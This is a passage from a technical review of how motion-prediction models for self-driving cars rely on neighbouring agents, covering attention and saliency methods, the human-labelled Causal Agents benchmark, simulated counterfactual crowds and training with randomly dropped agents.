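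The results for single objects are much less reliable. Only 40% of the objects among a scene's top three stayed there across three runs with different random seeds. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, and the size of the shift was almost uncorrelated with whether accuracy improved. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but random variation would look much the same. They don't report how far the path moves when the generator repaints a patch of empty road, so it's unclear how much of a 0.35 m shift is due to the missing car.

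The test conditions were also unusual for the model. It received one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out, so its input didn't show how anything else had been moving.

Both studies examine how a car plans its own motion, which limits what they show about predicting other road users. The planner can measure its own speed directly but has to detect other road users in the images before it can react to them, so if erasing a pedestrian changes nothing, the system may have ignored her or never detected her. A system that brakes for a pedestrian would also not necessarily predict that another driver would brake. UniAD does forecast other agents before planning, but Yang and colleagues explained only the plan. The finding that transfers to prediction is that a model's reliance on individual objects can be unstable even when broad patterns, such as the response to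 red lights, make sense. Jost and colleagues found something similar for neighbours in models that predict other vehicles.

### Attention weights and saliency maps

Many papers on motion prediction skip these tests and instead plot the model's attention weights, which are easy to obtain because a transformer already computes them. *AgentFormer* (2021), for instance, reports from such plots that the model attends more to an agent's own track than to other agents' tracks, and more to nearby agents than to distant ones.

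Attention weights are weak evidence of reliance. The weights in a layer sum to one, so the layer must assign them even if no neighbour matters. It then multiplies a neighbour's weight by a vector that may be close to zero, and later layers may discard the result. After the first layer, each agent's vector also contains information from the others, so weight on the van may reflect what its vector has absorbed about the pedestrian. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) makes the related point that, in a camera-based planner, a strongly active internal feature shows that the network has recognised something, but the chosen path may not depend on it.

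In the best-known test, which used text models, Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. They also removed one word at a time, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the resulting changes didn't consistently match the attention weights either. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which adds that the debate was mostly about simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism.

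In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether attention shows which neighbours affect a motion prediction. They trained LaneGCN, a graph network with attention between agents, and used it to predict the recording car's path in 2,000 scenes. They scored each neighbour by the size of its whole attention vector, which is a better measure than the attention weight alone, and then removed the top-scoring neighbour. The correlation between that neighbour's score and how far the predicted path moved was 0.477, which they interpreted as support for using attention to rank neighbours.

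Their table gives the correlation between the score and the change in error as 0.228, but two columns have almost certainly been swapped, because 0.228 is the square of 0.477 and the same relation holds in every row. If so, the correct figure is 0.128, and attention accounts for 23% of the variation in how far the path moves and less than 2% of the variation in how the error changes. Attention is therefore a rough guide to which neighbour affects the output, but it is nearly useless for identifying which one improves the prediction.

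Carrasco Limeros and colleagues checked their attention weights in a similar way. Removing the highest-attention connections changed the prediction in 57% of cases, while keeping only those connections changed it in 96%. The low-attention connections were evidently needed too, although there were more of them to remove. GNNExplainer, a method that learns which connections a graph network needs, did no better, with corresponding figures of 47% and 97%.

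Saliency maps colour an image by how strongly each pixel affects the output. Jost and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which many saliency methods behaved like edge detectors and gave maps that didn't depend on what the network had learned. Integrated gradients are better founded, but their maps still need checking. *TuringPAI* (2026) shows such maps for a driving model in two left turns, one of which has extra colour around a pedestrian or cyclist. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue. Erasing the person and running the model again would be a stronger test.

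### Why the methods can disagree

Even sound methods can produce different attributions for the same model. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model predicts that a car will travel at the speed of the car ahead, 10 m/s, or the safe speed for the bend, 15 m/s, whichever is lower. The table shows how much of the predicted speed, in m/s, each method assigns to each input.

| Method | Car ahead | Bend |
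| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley values, with zero for a missing input | 5 | 5 |
| Setting one input to zero | 10 | 10 |
| Removing one limit altogether | 5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give all the credit to the car ahead because it sets the lower of the two speed limits at every point on the straight line from zero to the real input. Shapley values split the credit between the car ahead and the bend because the prediction stays at zero until both inputs are present. Setting either input to zero reduces the predicted speed to zero. But removing the car ahead altogether raises the prediction from 10 to 15 m/s, and removing the bend changes nothing.

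All four are calculated correctly, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values somewhat subjective. For a question about neighbours, though, the last row is usually the most relevant because it compares the real scene with the same scene without the other car, whereas a zero baseline would put a stationary car in its place.

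## Removing the agents that people judge relevant or irrelevant

Removing a car from a model's input shows whether the prediction depends on that car. To judge whether it should, we also need to know which agents mattered to the target. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had labellers go through the validation scenes of the Waymo dataset and mark every agent that could influence the driver. The researchers then deleted the unmarked agents and measured how much the accuracy of several models changed. If those agents are irrelevant, a good model should predict the same paths without them.

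### How people labelled the agents

The target in every scene is the recording vehicle, the self-driving car that carried the cameras and laser scanners. Roelofs and colleagues defined a causal agent as one "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way", which includes agents that would only make a driver wary. Labellers viewed 20-second segments and marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that was causal at any point. If the car at the corner were the recording vehicle, the pedestrian at the kerb would count as causal if she seemed likely to step into the road, even if she never did, but the van parked across the road probably wouldn't count.

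The benchmark works only if the unmarked agents are irrelevant, so Roelofs and colleagues told labellers to mark an agent whenever they were unsure. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal on average, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal agents were on average 28.4 m from the recording vehicle, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians, perhaps because many vehicles were parked and many pedestrians were on the pavement.

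All five labellers chose most of the causal agents, while 24% of the causal agents received only one vote. This is far more agreement than chance would produce. If the labellers had marked agents at random, at a rate that still made 13% of all agents causal, about 95% of the causal agents would have had only one vote.

Still, nearly a quarter of the causal agents were marked by only one person out of five. Other causal labels are doubtful because the models work on 9.1-second windows cut from the 20-second segments. A cyclist who mattered only near the end of a segment also counts as causal in a window that ended before she came close. Both problems should make the causal group look less important to the models than the agents that truly mattered.

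### Four kinds of removal

Roelofs and colleagues deleted an agent by marking its track as invalid at every time step, and checked that each model then ignored it. They made four altered versions of the scenes:

- without any of the non-causal agents
- without a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the causal ones
- without static agents, meaning those that moved less than 0.1 m
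- without any of the causal agents

In a scene with 40 agents, five of them causal, the version without non-causal agents lacks 35 agents, while the version without causal agents lacks only five. The static agents are probably mostly parked cars, but removing them would also remove a pedestrian who stands at the kerb throughout.

The study tested three networks: MultiPath++, which is built on LSTMs, and the transformers SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Of the six versions trained, some predicted only the recording vehicle and others predicted every agent. Each version made six guesses, and minADE was averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds.

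Gains in some scenes and losses in others cancel out in an average, so Roelofs and colleagues took the size of the change in each scene, whatever its direction, and averaged that:

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{before}}\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of scenes. This measures reliance as a change in accuracy, but it treats an improvement and a deterioration of the same size alike, so small random changes add up instead of cancelling out.

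### How much the predictions changed

For the version of MultiPath++ that predicts only the recording vehicle, the results were as follows. Errors and changes are in metres.

| Agents removed | Average minADE | Average change per scene | Scenes that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.376 | – | – |
| All non-causal | 0.395 | 0.141 | 43.0% |
| Equal number of non-causal | 0.378 | 0.062 | 49.6% |
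| Static | 0.387 | 0.094 | 51.0% |
| Causal | 0.425 | 0.153 | 42.7% |

Deleting all the non-causal agents raised the average error by only 1.9 cm, or 5%, but the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 14.1 cm, up or down, which is 37.5% of the original error. Scenes where the error rose therefore added 8.0 cm to the average, while scenes where it fell subtracted 6.1 cm. The paper's abstract reports a relative change in minADE of 25 to 38% across the models, which is easy to misread as a rise in error of that size.

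In most scenes the error changed by no more than 10 cm, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight metres. Roelofs and colleagues show one such scene, in which removing the non-causal agents raised SceneTransformer's minADE from 0.282 m to 4.17 m. The recording vehicle turned right, but none of the six predicted paths turned right after the removal.

Removing causal agents improved the prediction in 42.7% of scenes, even though the recorded path still contains the vehicle's reaction to them. This doesn't show that the model misused those agents, because the count includes scenes where the error fell by only a millimetre. Even a perfect model would sometimes predict better without an agent that matters, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian at the corner. The generous labels must also account for some of these scenes.

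A fairer comparison is between removing causal agents and removing an equal number of non-causal ones. Averaged over the six versions, the change per scene was 14.5 cm for causal agents and 5.1 cm for non-causal agents, so the models were nearly three times as sensitive to the agents that people had marked.

The ordinary averages, which Roelofs and colleagues report but barely discuss, separate the groups much more clearly. Based on their figures for the six versions, the error rose by an average of 4.2 cm when the causal agents were removed, 2.1 cm when all the non-causal agents were removed, and 0.3 cm when only as many non-causal agents as causal ones were removed. The models evidently got useful information from the agents that people marked, and almost none from a few of the others. The 5.1 cm change per scene in the last case consisted mostly of increases and decreases that cancelled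 out.

Distance could explain some of this, because causal agents are closer to the recording vehicle. A model that responded to agents because they were nearby would produce a similar pattern, even if it did not distinguish relevant agents from irrelevant ones. Matching the removed agents by distance as well as by number would have separated the two explanations. Distance does play a part, since the models' errors usually changed less when the removed agents were far away, although SceneTransformer's results were noisy. Wayformer was the least affected by removing distant agents.

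The models rank differently depending on whether the change in error is measured in relative or absolute terms. When the non-causal agents were removed, the version of MultiPath++ that predicts every agent had the smallest relative change, 25.1%, but mainly because its original error was the largest, at 0.900 m. Its error changed by 22.6 cm per scene, more than any other version's. The joint version of SceneTransformer had a larger relative change than the marginal version, 34.5% against 26.6%. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that modelling agents jointly makes a network attend more to irrelevant ones.

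They also measured how much the predictions changed, without using the true path. They drew the predicted paths before and after the removal on a grid of half-metre cells, then divided the number of cells that both sets crossed by the number that either set crossed. The predictions again changed least when they removed a few non-causal agents, and considerably more when they removed all the non-causal agents or the causal ones. This measure ignores speed by design, so it may miss interactions that drivers settle by slowing down.

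### Reading the road from parked cars

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that models infer where the road is from agents that no driver would react to, even though all the models also receive a detailed map. They point to scenes in which the predictions stopped following the road layout after these non-causal agents were removed. In one, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their model, but its map lacked road edges, so it had more need for other inputs that indicate where the edges are.

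If models used parked cars in this way, removing static agents should make them less accurate. Removing them raised the errors of MultiPath++ and Wayformer by only 2 to 3%, and SceneTransformer became more accurate. Its error fell from 0.493 to 0.462 m for the joint version and from 0.305 to 0.291 m for the marginal version that predicts every agent. Parked cars clearly affected SceneTransformer's predictions, but on balance they made them worse. The explanation may be right for individual scenes, and moving traffic could also reveal the layout, but the averages give the explanation little support.

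Unfamiliarity is at least as plausible an explanation. Removing all the non-causal agents leaves about an eighth of the usual traffic, and such scenes may be rare in the training data. Sensitivity rose with the share of agents removed and fell when models were trained on scenes with randomly deleted agents, as one would expect if sparse scenes were the problem.

Another possibility is that the models had learned coincidences. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps, meaning its error on new scenes started to rise. In one scene, a copy that Roelofs and colleagues had trained for a million steps predicted that the vehicle would slow down when the road ahead became emptier. More training data reduced the effect of removing the non-causal agents. For the version that predicts every agent, removing them changed the error by 44.8 cm per scene (37% of the original error) after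 training on 10% of the data, and by 22.6 cm (25%) after training on all of it. This fits the Shapley results for QEANet, which also pointed to learned coincidences.

The very large changes probably have a simpler cause. A model that predicts six paths can cover only some of the possible manoeuvres, and several of its paths may go straight at different speeds. If deleting a few distant cars changes the output from five straight paths and one right turn to six straight paths, and the vehicle turns right, minADE rises by metres, even though the underlying probabilities might hardly differ.

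### When irrelevant agents are relevant after all

All of this assumes that the recording vehicle would have driven the same way without the non-causal agents. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) disputes that assumption on two grounds.

One is that the labels overlook indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle behind a queue of five cars. If the car at the front of the queue brakes, the car just ahead of the recording vehicle will eventually brake too. They expected labellers to mark only the car just ahead, and say that in ambiguous situations they didn't expect anyone to reason about such chains. (The printed instructions don't mention chains at all, so some labellers may have marked the front car anyway.)

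This could make good predictions look like failures. Suppose the model's input ends just as the front car brakes. The car directly ahead of the recording vehicle is still going at full speed, so the front car is the only sign that everyone will soon have to slow down. A model that uses this cue will predict better than one that doesn't, and its predictions will get worse when the benchmark removes the front car. The benchmark would count that as sensitivity to an irrelevant agent.

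Rahimi and colleagues also object that labellers judged agents individually, whereas the benchmark removes them all at once. If two pedestrians are each blocking a car, for example, the car can go only when both are removed. When they reran scenes in a crowd simulator without chosen pedestrians, the target often took a different path once more than two individually non-causal neighbours were gone. A model that correctly predicted the new path would look fragile, because the benchmark would still compare its prediction with the old one. Rahimi and colleagues, however, write that removal in groups can make a model look more robust than it is.

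This second objection is weaker for human labels than for simulated ones. In the simulator, a neighbour is non-causal if removing it alone barely changes the target's path, so both blocking pedestrians would count as non-causal. A person asked who influences the driver would surely mark both. Roelofs and colleagues use the same example to argue for human labels over algorithms that remove one agent at a time. The simulated crowds are also much more tightly connected than traffic. In the standard set, about eight of the 13 pedestrians in a scene influence the target directly, whereas labellers marked only 13% of the agents in Waymo scenes. The objection about chains matters more on the road, where cars often queue.

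Both objections mostly weaken the headline figure of 25 to 38%. They have little effect on the comparison of equal numbers, because it removes only a few non-causal agents per scene.

### Newer models against the same labels

Jost and colleagues repeated the removals with MTR and EDA, two of the Waymo models from their Shapley study. Removing the causal agents changed the error by 61.7% per scene for MTR and 72.7% for EDA. Removing the non-causal agents changed it by 12.7% and 17.0%.

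These models distinguish the two groups much better than the older ones. MTR was almost five times as sensitive to causal agents as to all the non-causal ones together, and EDA was over four times as sensitive. In the 2022 study, the corresponding changes, averaged over the six versions, were nearly equal at 14.5 and 13.1 cm. The amount of training data can't explain the improvement. Jost and colleagues used only 20% of the Waymo training set, and less data made MultiPath++ more sensitive to non-causal agents. Architecture is the obvious candidate, although the two studies may have differed in other ways.

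The 61.7% includes improvements as well as losses, so it doesn't establish the strong loss of performance that Jost and colleagues describe. Most of the change was probably for the worse, though, since removing every neighbour had clearly raised MTR's average error.

They also compared the labels with the Shapley values of individual agents, calculated for five separately trained copies of MTR, and the results were much less favourable. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction, and many made it worse. Non-causal agents followed the random baseline. The causal agents that helped all five copies lowered the negative log-likelihood by only about 0.5 on average, while the non-causal agents that harmed all five raised it by more than 4.

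A model can depend heavily on causal agents as a group even if most of them barely help. One car ahead of the target may account for nearly all of the group's effect, while the other marked agents look no better than chance. As with the agreement between training runs, counting how often an agent helps gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. Agents with only one vote, and those that mattered only at another point in the 20 seconds, would increase the number of agents with small, random effects.

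An agent can also influence the driver without helping the model, if the vehicle's own track already shows the driver's reaction. The removal results don't fit well with Jost and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't prioritize causally relevant agents. A more cautious reading is that MTR responds strongly to some of the agents people consider relevant, but that a human label is weak evidence of whether a given agent will improve the model's prediction.

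None of this explains why some non-causal agents have large harmful effects. Hindsight could produce a few of these effects, as it would for a perfect model, but this shouldn't happen often with agents that no driver would react to. These cases therefore look more like model errors.

### Judging influence and forecasting a path

The labellers watched a whole segment and judged who would affect a driver, often after seeing what the vehicle did. Someone forecasting the vehicle's path would not see the rest of the recording. The labels therefore may not reflect the cues people use to predict traffic, and a mismatch between a model and the labels does not necessarily mean that the model misses what a person would notice.

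The labels also apply only to whole agents. They don't show whether a labeller marked a pedestrian because of her position, her speed or a glance at the car, and they can't show how much the labeller relied on the road layout or the vehicle's own movement. A labeller might mark the pedestrian as causal and still predict the car's path almost entirely from how it was slowing down.

An experimenter could find out which cues people use by asking them to predict the target's path in the same scenes with and without the neighbours. No such experiment seems to exist for traffic. Sluimer (2025), in *Human predictions of another vehicle at an intersection*, notes a lack of research on how people predict other vehicles beyond yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a driver will accept a gap. In Sluimer's own experiment, 30 people predicted which way a car would go at an intersection. The car's heading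 and position influenced their answers most, while braking and indicators mainly affected their confidence. The scenes had no other traffic, so the experiment could not test whether people use neighbours.

People may well rely on the target's current motion as heavily as many models do. *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions* (Elahi, Li and Tian, 2024) showed participants clips of pedestrians from a driver's viewpoint and asked whether each pedestrian would be walking or standing one, three or five seconds later. In 76% of the 700 answers, participants predicted that the pedestrian would carry on as before, although about half of the clips led up to a change. Pooling the ten answers for each clip gave the right result in only 53% of cases. This rose to 67% when the study instead asked other participants whether the pedestrian would start or stop walking.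 So people's first guess resembled constant velocity, but partly because of how the question was worded. The study didn't hide or add any neighbours.

Azaad and Sebanz (2023), in *Predicting others' actions from their social contexts*, removed a neighbour, though not in traffic. They filmed a person walking towards a table or sofa where a partner stood waiting, then digitally erased the partner from a copy of each video. Each video stopped before the walker arrived, and participants touched the point on the screen where they had last seen the walker. Participants placed the walker further along the path when the partner was visible than when the partner had been erased. Azaad and Sebanz take this as a sign that participants expected the walker to continue to the furniture. The effect remained in a second experiment that replaced the partner with a scrambled image.

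This is good evidence that a bystander can affect how people perceive a walk, but weaker evidence about forecasting. Participants in the first experiment also chose between two possible end points, and the partner's presence did not affect their choice.

A football experiment comes closer to testing a forecast, although of the ball rather than a player. In *Anticipation in soccer*, Ivosevic and Stöckel (2025) showed 23 experienced and 23 inexperienced players videos of corner kicks and asked where the ball would land, measuring their errors in fields 1.5 m wide. Some videos blurred the attacking players, who knew from the kicker's hand signal how long the kick was meant to be. When the video stopped 150 milliseconds before the kick, blurring the attackers raised the experienced players' average error from 3.58 to 4.20 fields, or by nearly a metre. The inexperienced players' error hardly changed,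 from 4.09 to 4.15 fields. Apparently, only the experienced players used the attackers' runs to judge where the ball would land.

By 150 milliseconds after the kick, the experienced players no longer needed to see the attackers, presumably because they could now tell where the ball was going from its flight. Their error was 3.20 fields with the attackers blurred and 3.37 with everyone visible.

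## Testing models against simulated counterfactual scenes

The labellers in the Waymo study had to judge who influenced the driver because no recording shows what the driver would have done otherwise. For example, nobody can rerun the moment at the corner without the pedestrian. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, cite the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 description of the general problem, which is that each case reveals only one of its possible outcomes. Comparing the corner with similar corners that had no pedestrian wouldn't solve this problem, because streets with people on them also tend to be slower and busier in other ways.

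In a simulator, an experimenter can run a scene, delete one agent and run it again from the same starting point. If nothing else has changed, any difference in the target's path is due to the missing agent. This only works if the simulated agents react to one another, because if the target follows a fixed script, every neighbour will have an effect of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues replay scenes in the driving simulator CARLA to find out what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked or sped up. Their other road users follow fixed scripts, which is reasonable for the second or so that drivers need to respond.

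### A crowd that can be replayed

Rahimi and colleagues built their scenes with ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule for steering many agents at once. At every step, the rule computes the smallest change in relative velocity that would keep each pair of nearby simulated walkers from colliding within a set time. It assigns half of that change to each walker, so two people who meet head-on each step aside by half the necessary distance. Each walker then takes the permitted velocity closest to the one that would carry it straight to its goal at its preferred speed.

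The main dataset has 20,000 training scenes and 2,000 test scenes, all set in an open area. Each scene has a target walker and 7 to 17 neighbours. Rahimi and colleagues limited each walker's vision to nearby people within a 210° field, since pedestrians rarely react to someone behind them. They also made some walkers follow others, which produces more neighbours with no influence on the target or only an indirect one.

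They removed one neighbour at a time, because removing every combination would take far too many simulations.

The causal effect of neighbour $i$ is the average distance between the target's paths in the two simulations:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert y_t - y_t^{(-i)}\bigr\rVert$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's position at future step $t$ in the full scene, $y_t^{(-i)}$ is its position in the scene without neighbour $i$, and $T$ is the number of steps, which is 12 in these experiments.

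### Influence through a third person

Suppose a man is walking slowly across a square. A woman behind him swerves to get past and ends up in the target's way, so the target slows down. Without the man, the woman would have walked straight and the target would have kept its speed. The man therefore changed the target's motion, although the target reacted only to the woman.

To separate such cases, Rahimi and colleagues sort neighbours by the size of their effect and by whether the target could see them:

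- A non-causal agent has an effect below 0.02 (presumably metres).
- A direct causal agent has an effect above 0.1 and is in the target's view for at least one time step.
- An indirect causal agent has an effect above 0.1 but is never in view.

The woman is a direct causal agent. The elderly man is an indirect one only if the target never sees him. If he appears at the edge of its view for even a single step, he counts as direct, although he still influences the target only through her. The direct group therefore probably includes a fair number of agents like him, so comparing the two groups will understate how differently models handle direct and indirect influence.

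An average scene has 8.35 direct causal agents, 1.31 non-causal ones and 0.48 indirect ones. About two more neighbours per scene have effects between 0.02 and 0.1 and belong to none of these categories.

### Average causal error

A model has its own estimate of each neighbour's effect, which is how far its predicted path moves when that neighbour disappears from the input. This is reliance measured as a change in output, as in several earlier studies, but here there is a correct value to compare it with. The average causal error is the mean gap between the two:

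$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i\bigr|$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ is the model's estimate and $K$ is the number of neighbours.

Suppose that, over three steps of the scene in the square, removing the elderly man moves the target's true path by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m, an average of 0.6 m. The model's prediction moves by 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m, an average of 0.1 m, so its error for him is 0.5 m. The table adds the woman and a person walking behind the target. The last column gives the errors of a model that ignores all neighbours, so its prediction never moves.

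| Neighbour removed | True effect | Model's estimate | Error | Error if the model ignores everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elderly man | 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.60 m |
| Woman | 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m |
| Person behind | 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m |
| **Average** | | | **0.28 m** | **0.47 m** |

The measure compares the sizes of the two shifts but not their directions. If the target actually speeds up once the woman is gone, but the model predicts a slowdown that shifts it by the same distance, the causal error is zero. A low score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for modeling interactions well.

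### Results for six models

Rahimi and colleagues trained each model on the simulated scenes before testing it. D-LSTM is the network from TrajNet++ that uses a grid of relative velocities, S-LSTM is Social LSTM, STGCNN is Social-STGCNN, and AutoBots is a transformer from 2021. The table gives the ordinary path error (ADE) and the average causal error for each group of neighbours.

| Model | ADE | Non-causal | Direct | Indirect |
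| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

The version of the paper published in 2025 adds a newer transformer, Multi-Transmotion. It had the lowest path error, 0.237, but the highest causal errors, 0.723 for direct agents and 0.724 for indirect agents.

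Rahimi and colleagues take the low errors for non-causal agents as a sign that current models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, contrary to what the human-labelled benchmark had suggested. But a model that had learned nothing about interactions could also have low errors on these agents. The true effect of a non-causal agent is below 0.02 by definition, so a model that ignored every neighbour would have an error below 0.02, which none of the tested models achieved. The test is also milder than the one on Waymo scenes, because it removes one pedestrian and leaves a crowd of ordinary size, whereas the Waymo test removed most of the traffic at once.

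The errors for causal agents are larger and more informative. AutoBots and Multi-Transmotion predict paths best but have the largest errors for both direct and indirect agents, so choosing a model by its displacement error would have meant choosing one of the worst at estimating neighbours' effects. STGCNN had the smallest causal errors but responded about twice as strongly as Trajectron++ to pedestrians who had no causal effect, so it may respond more strongly to all pedestrians.

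The models can predict a path to within about 0.25 yet misjudge a neighbour's effect by 0.6 because they do noticeably worse once an influential neighbour is removed. The causal error for a neighbour can't exceed the sum of the model's path errors in the scenes with and without that neighbour. If AutoBots has its usual error of about 0.255 in the full scene, its error must average roughly 0.34 or more in the scenes that lack a direct causal agent. The same calculation for Multi-Transmotion gives about 0.49, twice its usual error. These figures are approximate because crowded scenes count for more in the causal averages. One explanation for the larger errors is that the models still predict the detour when there is no longer anyone to avoid.

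The average causal error ignores the sign of each error, so the table doesn't show whether the models react too little or too much. To check this, Rahimi and colleagues plotted AutoBots's estimated effects against the true effects. The estimates tended to be too low, and much too low for indirect agents. The researchers extend this finding to recent models generally, but they plotted only AutoBots.

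The table gives weaker support for a special weakness with indirect influence. Every model had a higher error for indirect agents than for direct ones, but the gap was 19% for Trajectron++, less than 4% for AutoBots and almost nothing for Multi-Transmotion. If indirect agents had larger true effects, that alone could produce such a gap. The test set also has only about 960 indirect neighbours, compared with about 16,700 direct ones. Still, there are good reasons to expect the weakness. Indirect agents make up only about 5% of the causal agents in training, and a network that encodes the target with one neighbour at a time has no obvious stage at which to compute how the elderly man will affect what the woman does.

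The earlier explanation, that street datasets contain too few interactions, can't fully account for why street-trained models gained so little from data on neighbours. In the simulated crowds, about two thirds of the neighbours directly affect the target, yet models trained on these crowds still misjudge the effects badly. Ordinary training may be part of the reason, because it rewards any method that predicts the correct path in the scene as it happened and never includes the same scene with someone missing. Rahimi and colleagues went on to use the simulated effects as a training signal.

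### Simulated walkers and real ones

These tests measure how well a model has learned ORCA, the simulator's rule for movement, which describes real people poorly. When Rahimi and colleagues used ORCA to predict the real pedestrians in ETH-UCY, its average error was 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. It also did far worse than a constant-velocity model, for which other studies report an error of about 0.52 m on the same dataset. This may be partly because ORCA needs to know where each person is heading, which a predictor has to guess.

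Limiting the field of view could also produce unnatural paths, as Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge. ORCA has each walker make half of the movement needed to avoid a collision, but a walker who can't see the other won't make their half.

Simulated walkers also lack social habits. Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010), in *The Walking Behaviour of Pedestrian Social Groups*, note that up to 70% of the people in a crowd are walking with friends, partners or family. Friends walking side by side influence each other's paths throughout the walk, even when they are not at risk of colliding, but ORCA treats a friend as another obstacle. *Social aspects of collision avoidance* argues that crowd simulators need to represent different kinds of groups, the relations within them and how they respond to passers-by. A model could do well on the ORCA scenes without capturing these social influences.

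Unlike real traffic, the simulation is also deterministic, so each neighbour has exactly one true effect. At the corner, the driver might wait for the pedestrian on most days and turn ahead of her on others. Removing her would then change the probabilities of the car's possible paths, which no single distance could describe. An average causal error for real traffic would have to compare distributions of paths.

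More realistic simulators exist, but a simulator that is realistic in ordinary scenes can still be wrong about altered ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) surveys current approaches to simulating traffic and finds that none offers a principled guarantee that its counterfactual results are valid. A simulator trained on recordings can learn the same coincidental patterns as a prediction model, and would then confirm the model's mistakes. The survey suggests collecting data from automated cars that deliberately test how people respond to them. These tests would be real interventions, although each encounter would still have only one observed outcome.

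For now, the ORCA results are best read as a test of what models can do under easy conditions. The walkers obey one fixed rule and interact often, and the training and test scenes come from the same source. Failure here is a bad sign for harder settings, though the error sizes probably don't carry over to real streets.

### Small changes to observed paths

Deleting a pedestrian is a large change to a scene, and a good model should often respond to it. Researchers have also tested changes so small that a good model should hardly respond. In *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) class both kinds of change as tests on perturbed data.

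*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) tested six models designed to take account of other people, including Social LSTM, Social-STGCNN and PECNet. The researchers shifted the observed positions of one pedestrian by a few centimetres, less than the typical error of a system that locates people from camera images. All six models then predicted collisions far more often, although real pedestrians almost always avoid them.

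This is a worst case because the researchers searched for the most damaging shifts; random noise did much less harm. In some scenes the predicted paths of the neighbours bent away from the altered pedestrian, but not far enough. Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the models have some, but limited, social understanding. They also found that the predictions depended too heavily on the last observed position, which fits the earlier finding that networks draw mostly on a pedestrian's latest step. An error of a few centimetres in that position can change the apparent speed and heading, and therefore the whole predicted path.

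## Training models to use the right neighbours

Models may misuse information about neighbouring agents because they have learned coincidental correlations, because their training data contains few sparse scenes, or because ordinary training never includes the same scene with one agent missing. Each explanation suggests a different change to training, so seeing which changes work helps test the explanations.

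If a change works, removing irrelevant agents should affect the predictions less, while removing relevant ones should still affect them. Lower error alone doesn't show this, because the model may have become better at using the map or the target's own past. Reduced sensitivity to irrelevant agents isn't enough either, because a model that ignored all its neighbours would score 100% on that test, as Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curb Your Attention*. When Roelofs and colleagues removed non-causal agents, Wayformer's predicted paths moved less than any other model's by one of their measures, but the same was true when they removed causal ones.

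### Dropping agents during training

The simplest change is to delete random agents from the training scenes and leave the target's recorded path as it was. Roelofs and colleagues tried this with the version of MultiPath++ that predicts every agent. In one experiment they dropped only motionless agents, such as parked cars, and in another they could drop any agent whose path the model didn't have to predict. Each of these agents had a 10% chance of being dropped, which worked better than 50% or 80%. They then tested each model by removing all agents that human labellers had considered irrelevant. Errors and changes are in metres.

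| Dropped in training | minADE | minADE after removal | Average change per scene | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Motionless agents | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |
| Any agents not predicted | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |

Dropping motionless agents made the model more accurate and less sensitive. Dropping agents whether or not they were moving lowered the relative sensitivity just as much but raised the error by 5%. The error probably rose because this sometimes deleted a car or pedestrian that the target was reacting to, but left the reaction in the path the model had to predict.

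Randomly deleting agents probably helped by making it harder for the model to memorise coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Training on more data, which should also weaken such coincidences, reduced sensitivity too. Deletion can't have helped mainly by getting the model used to empty roads, because the training scenes were still crowded. In a scene with 30 parked cars, the small drop rate removes about three, whereas the test removes roughly seven eighths of all agents.

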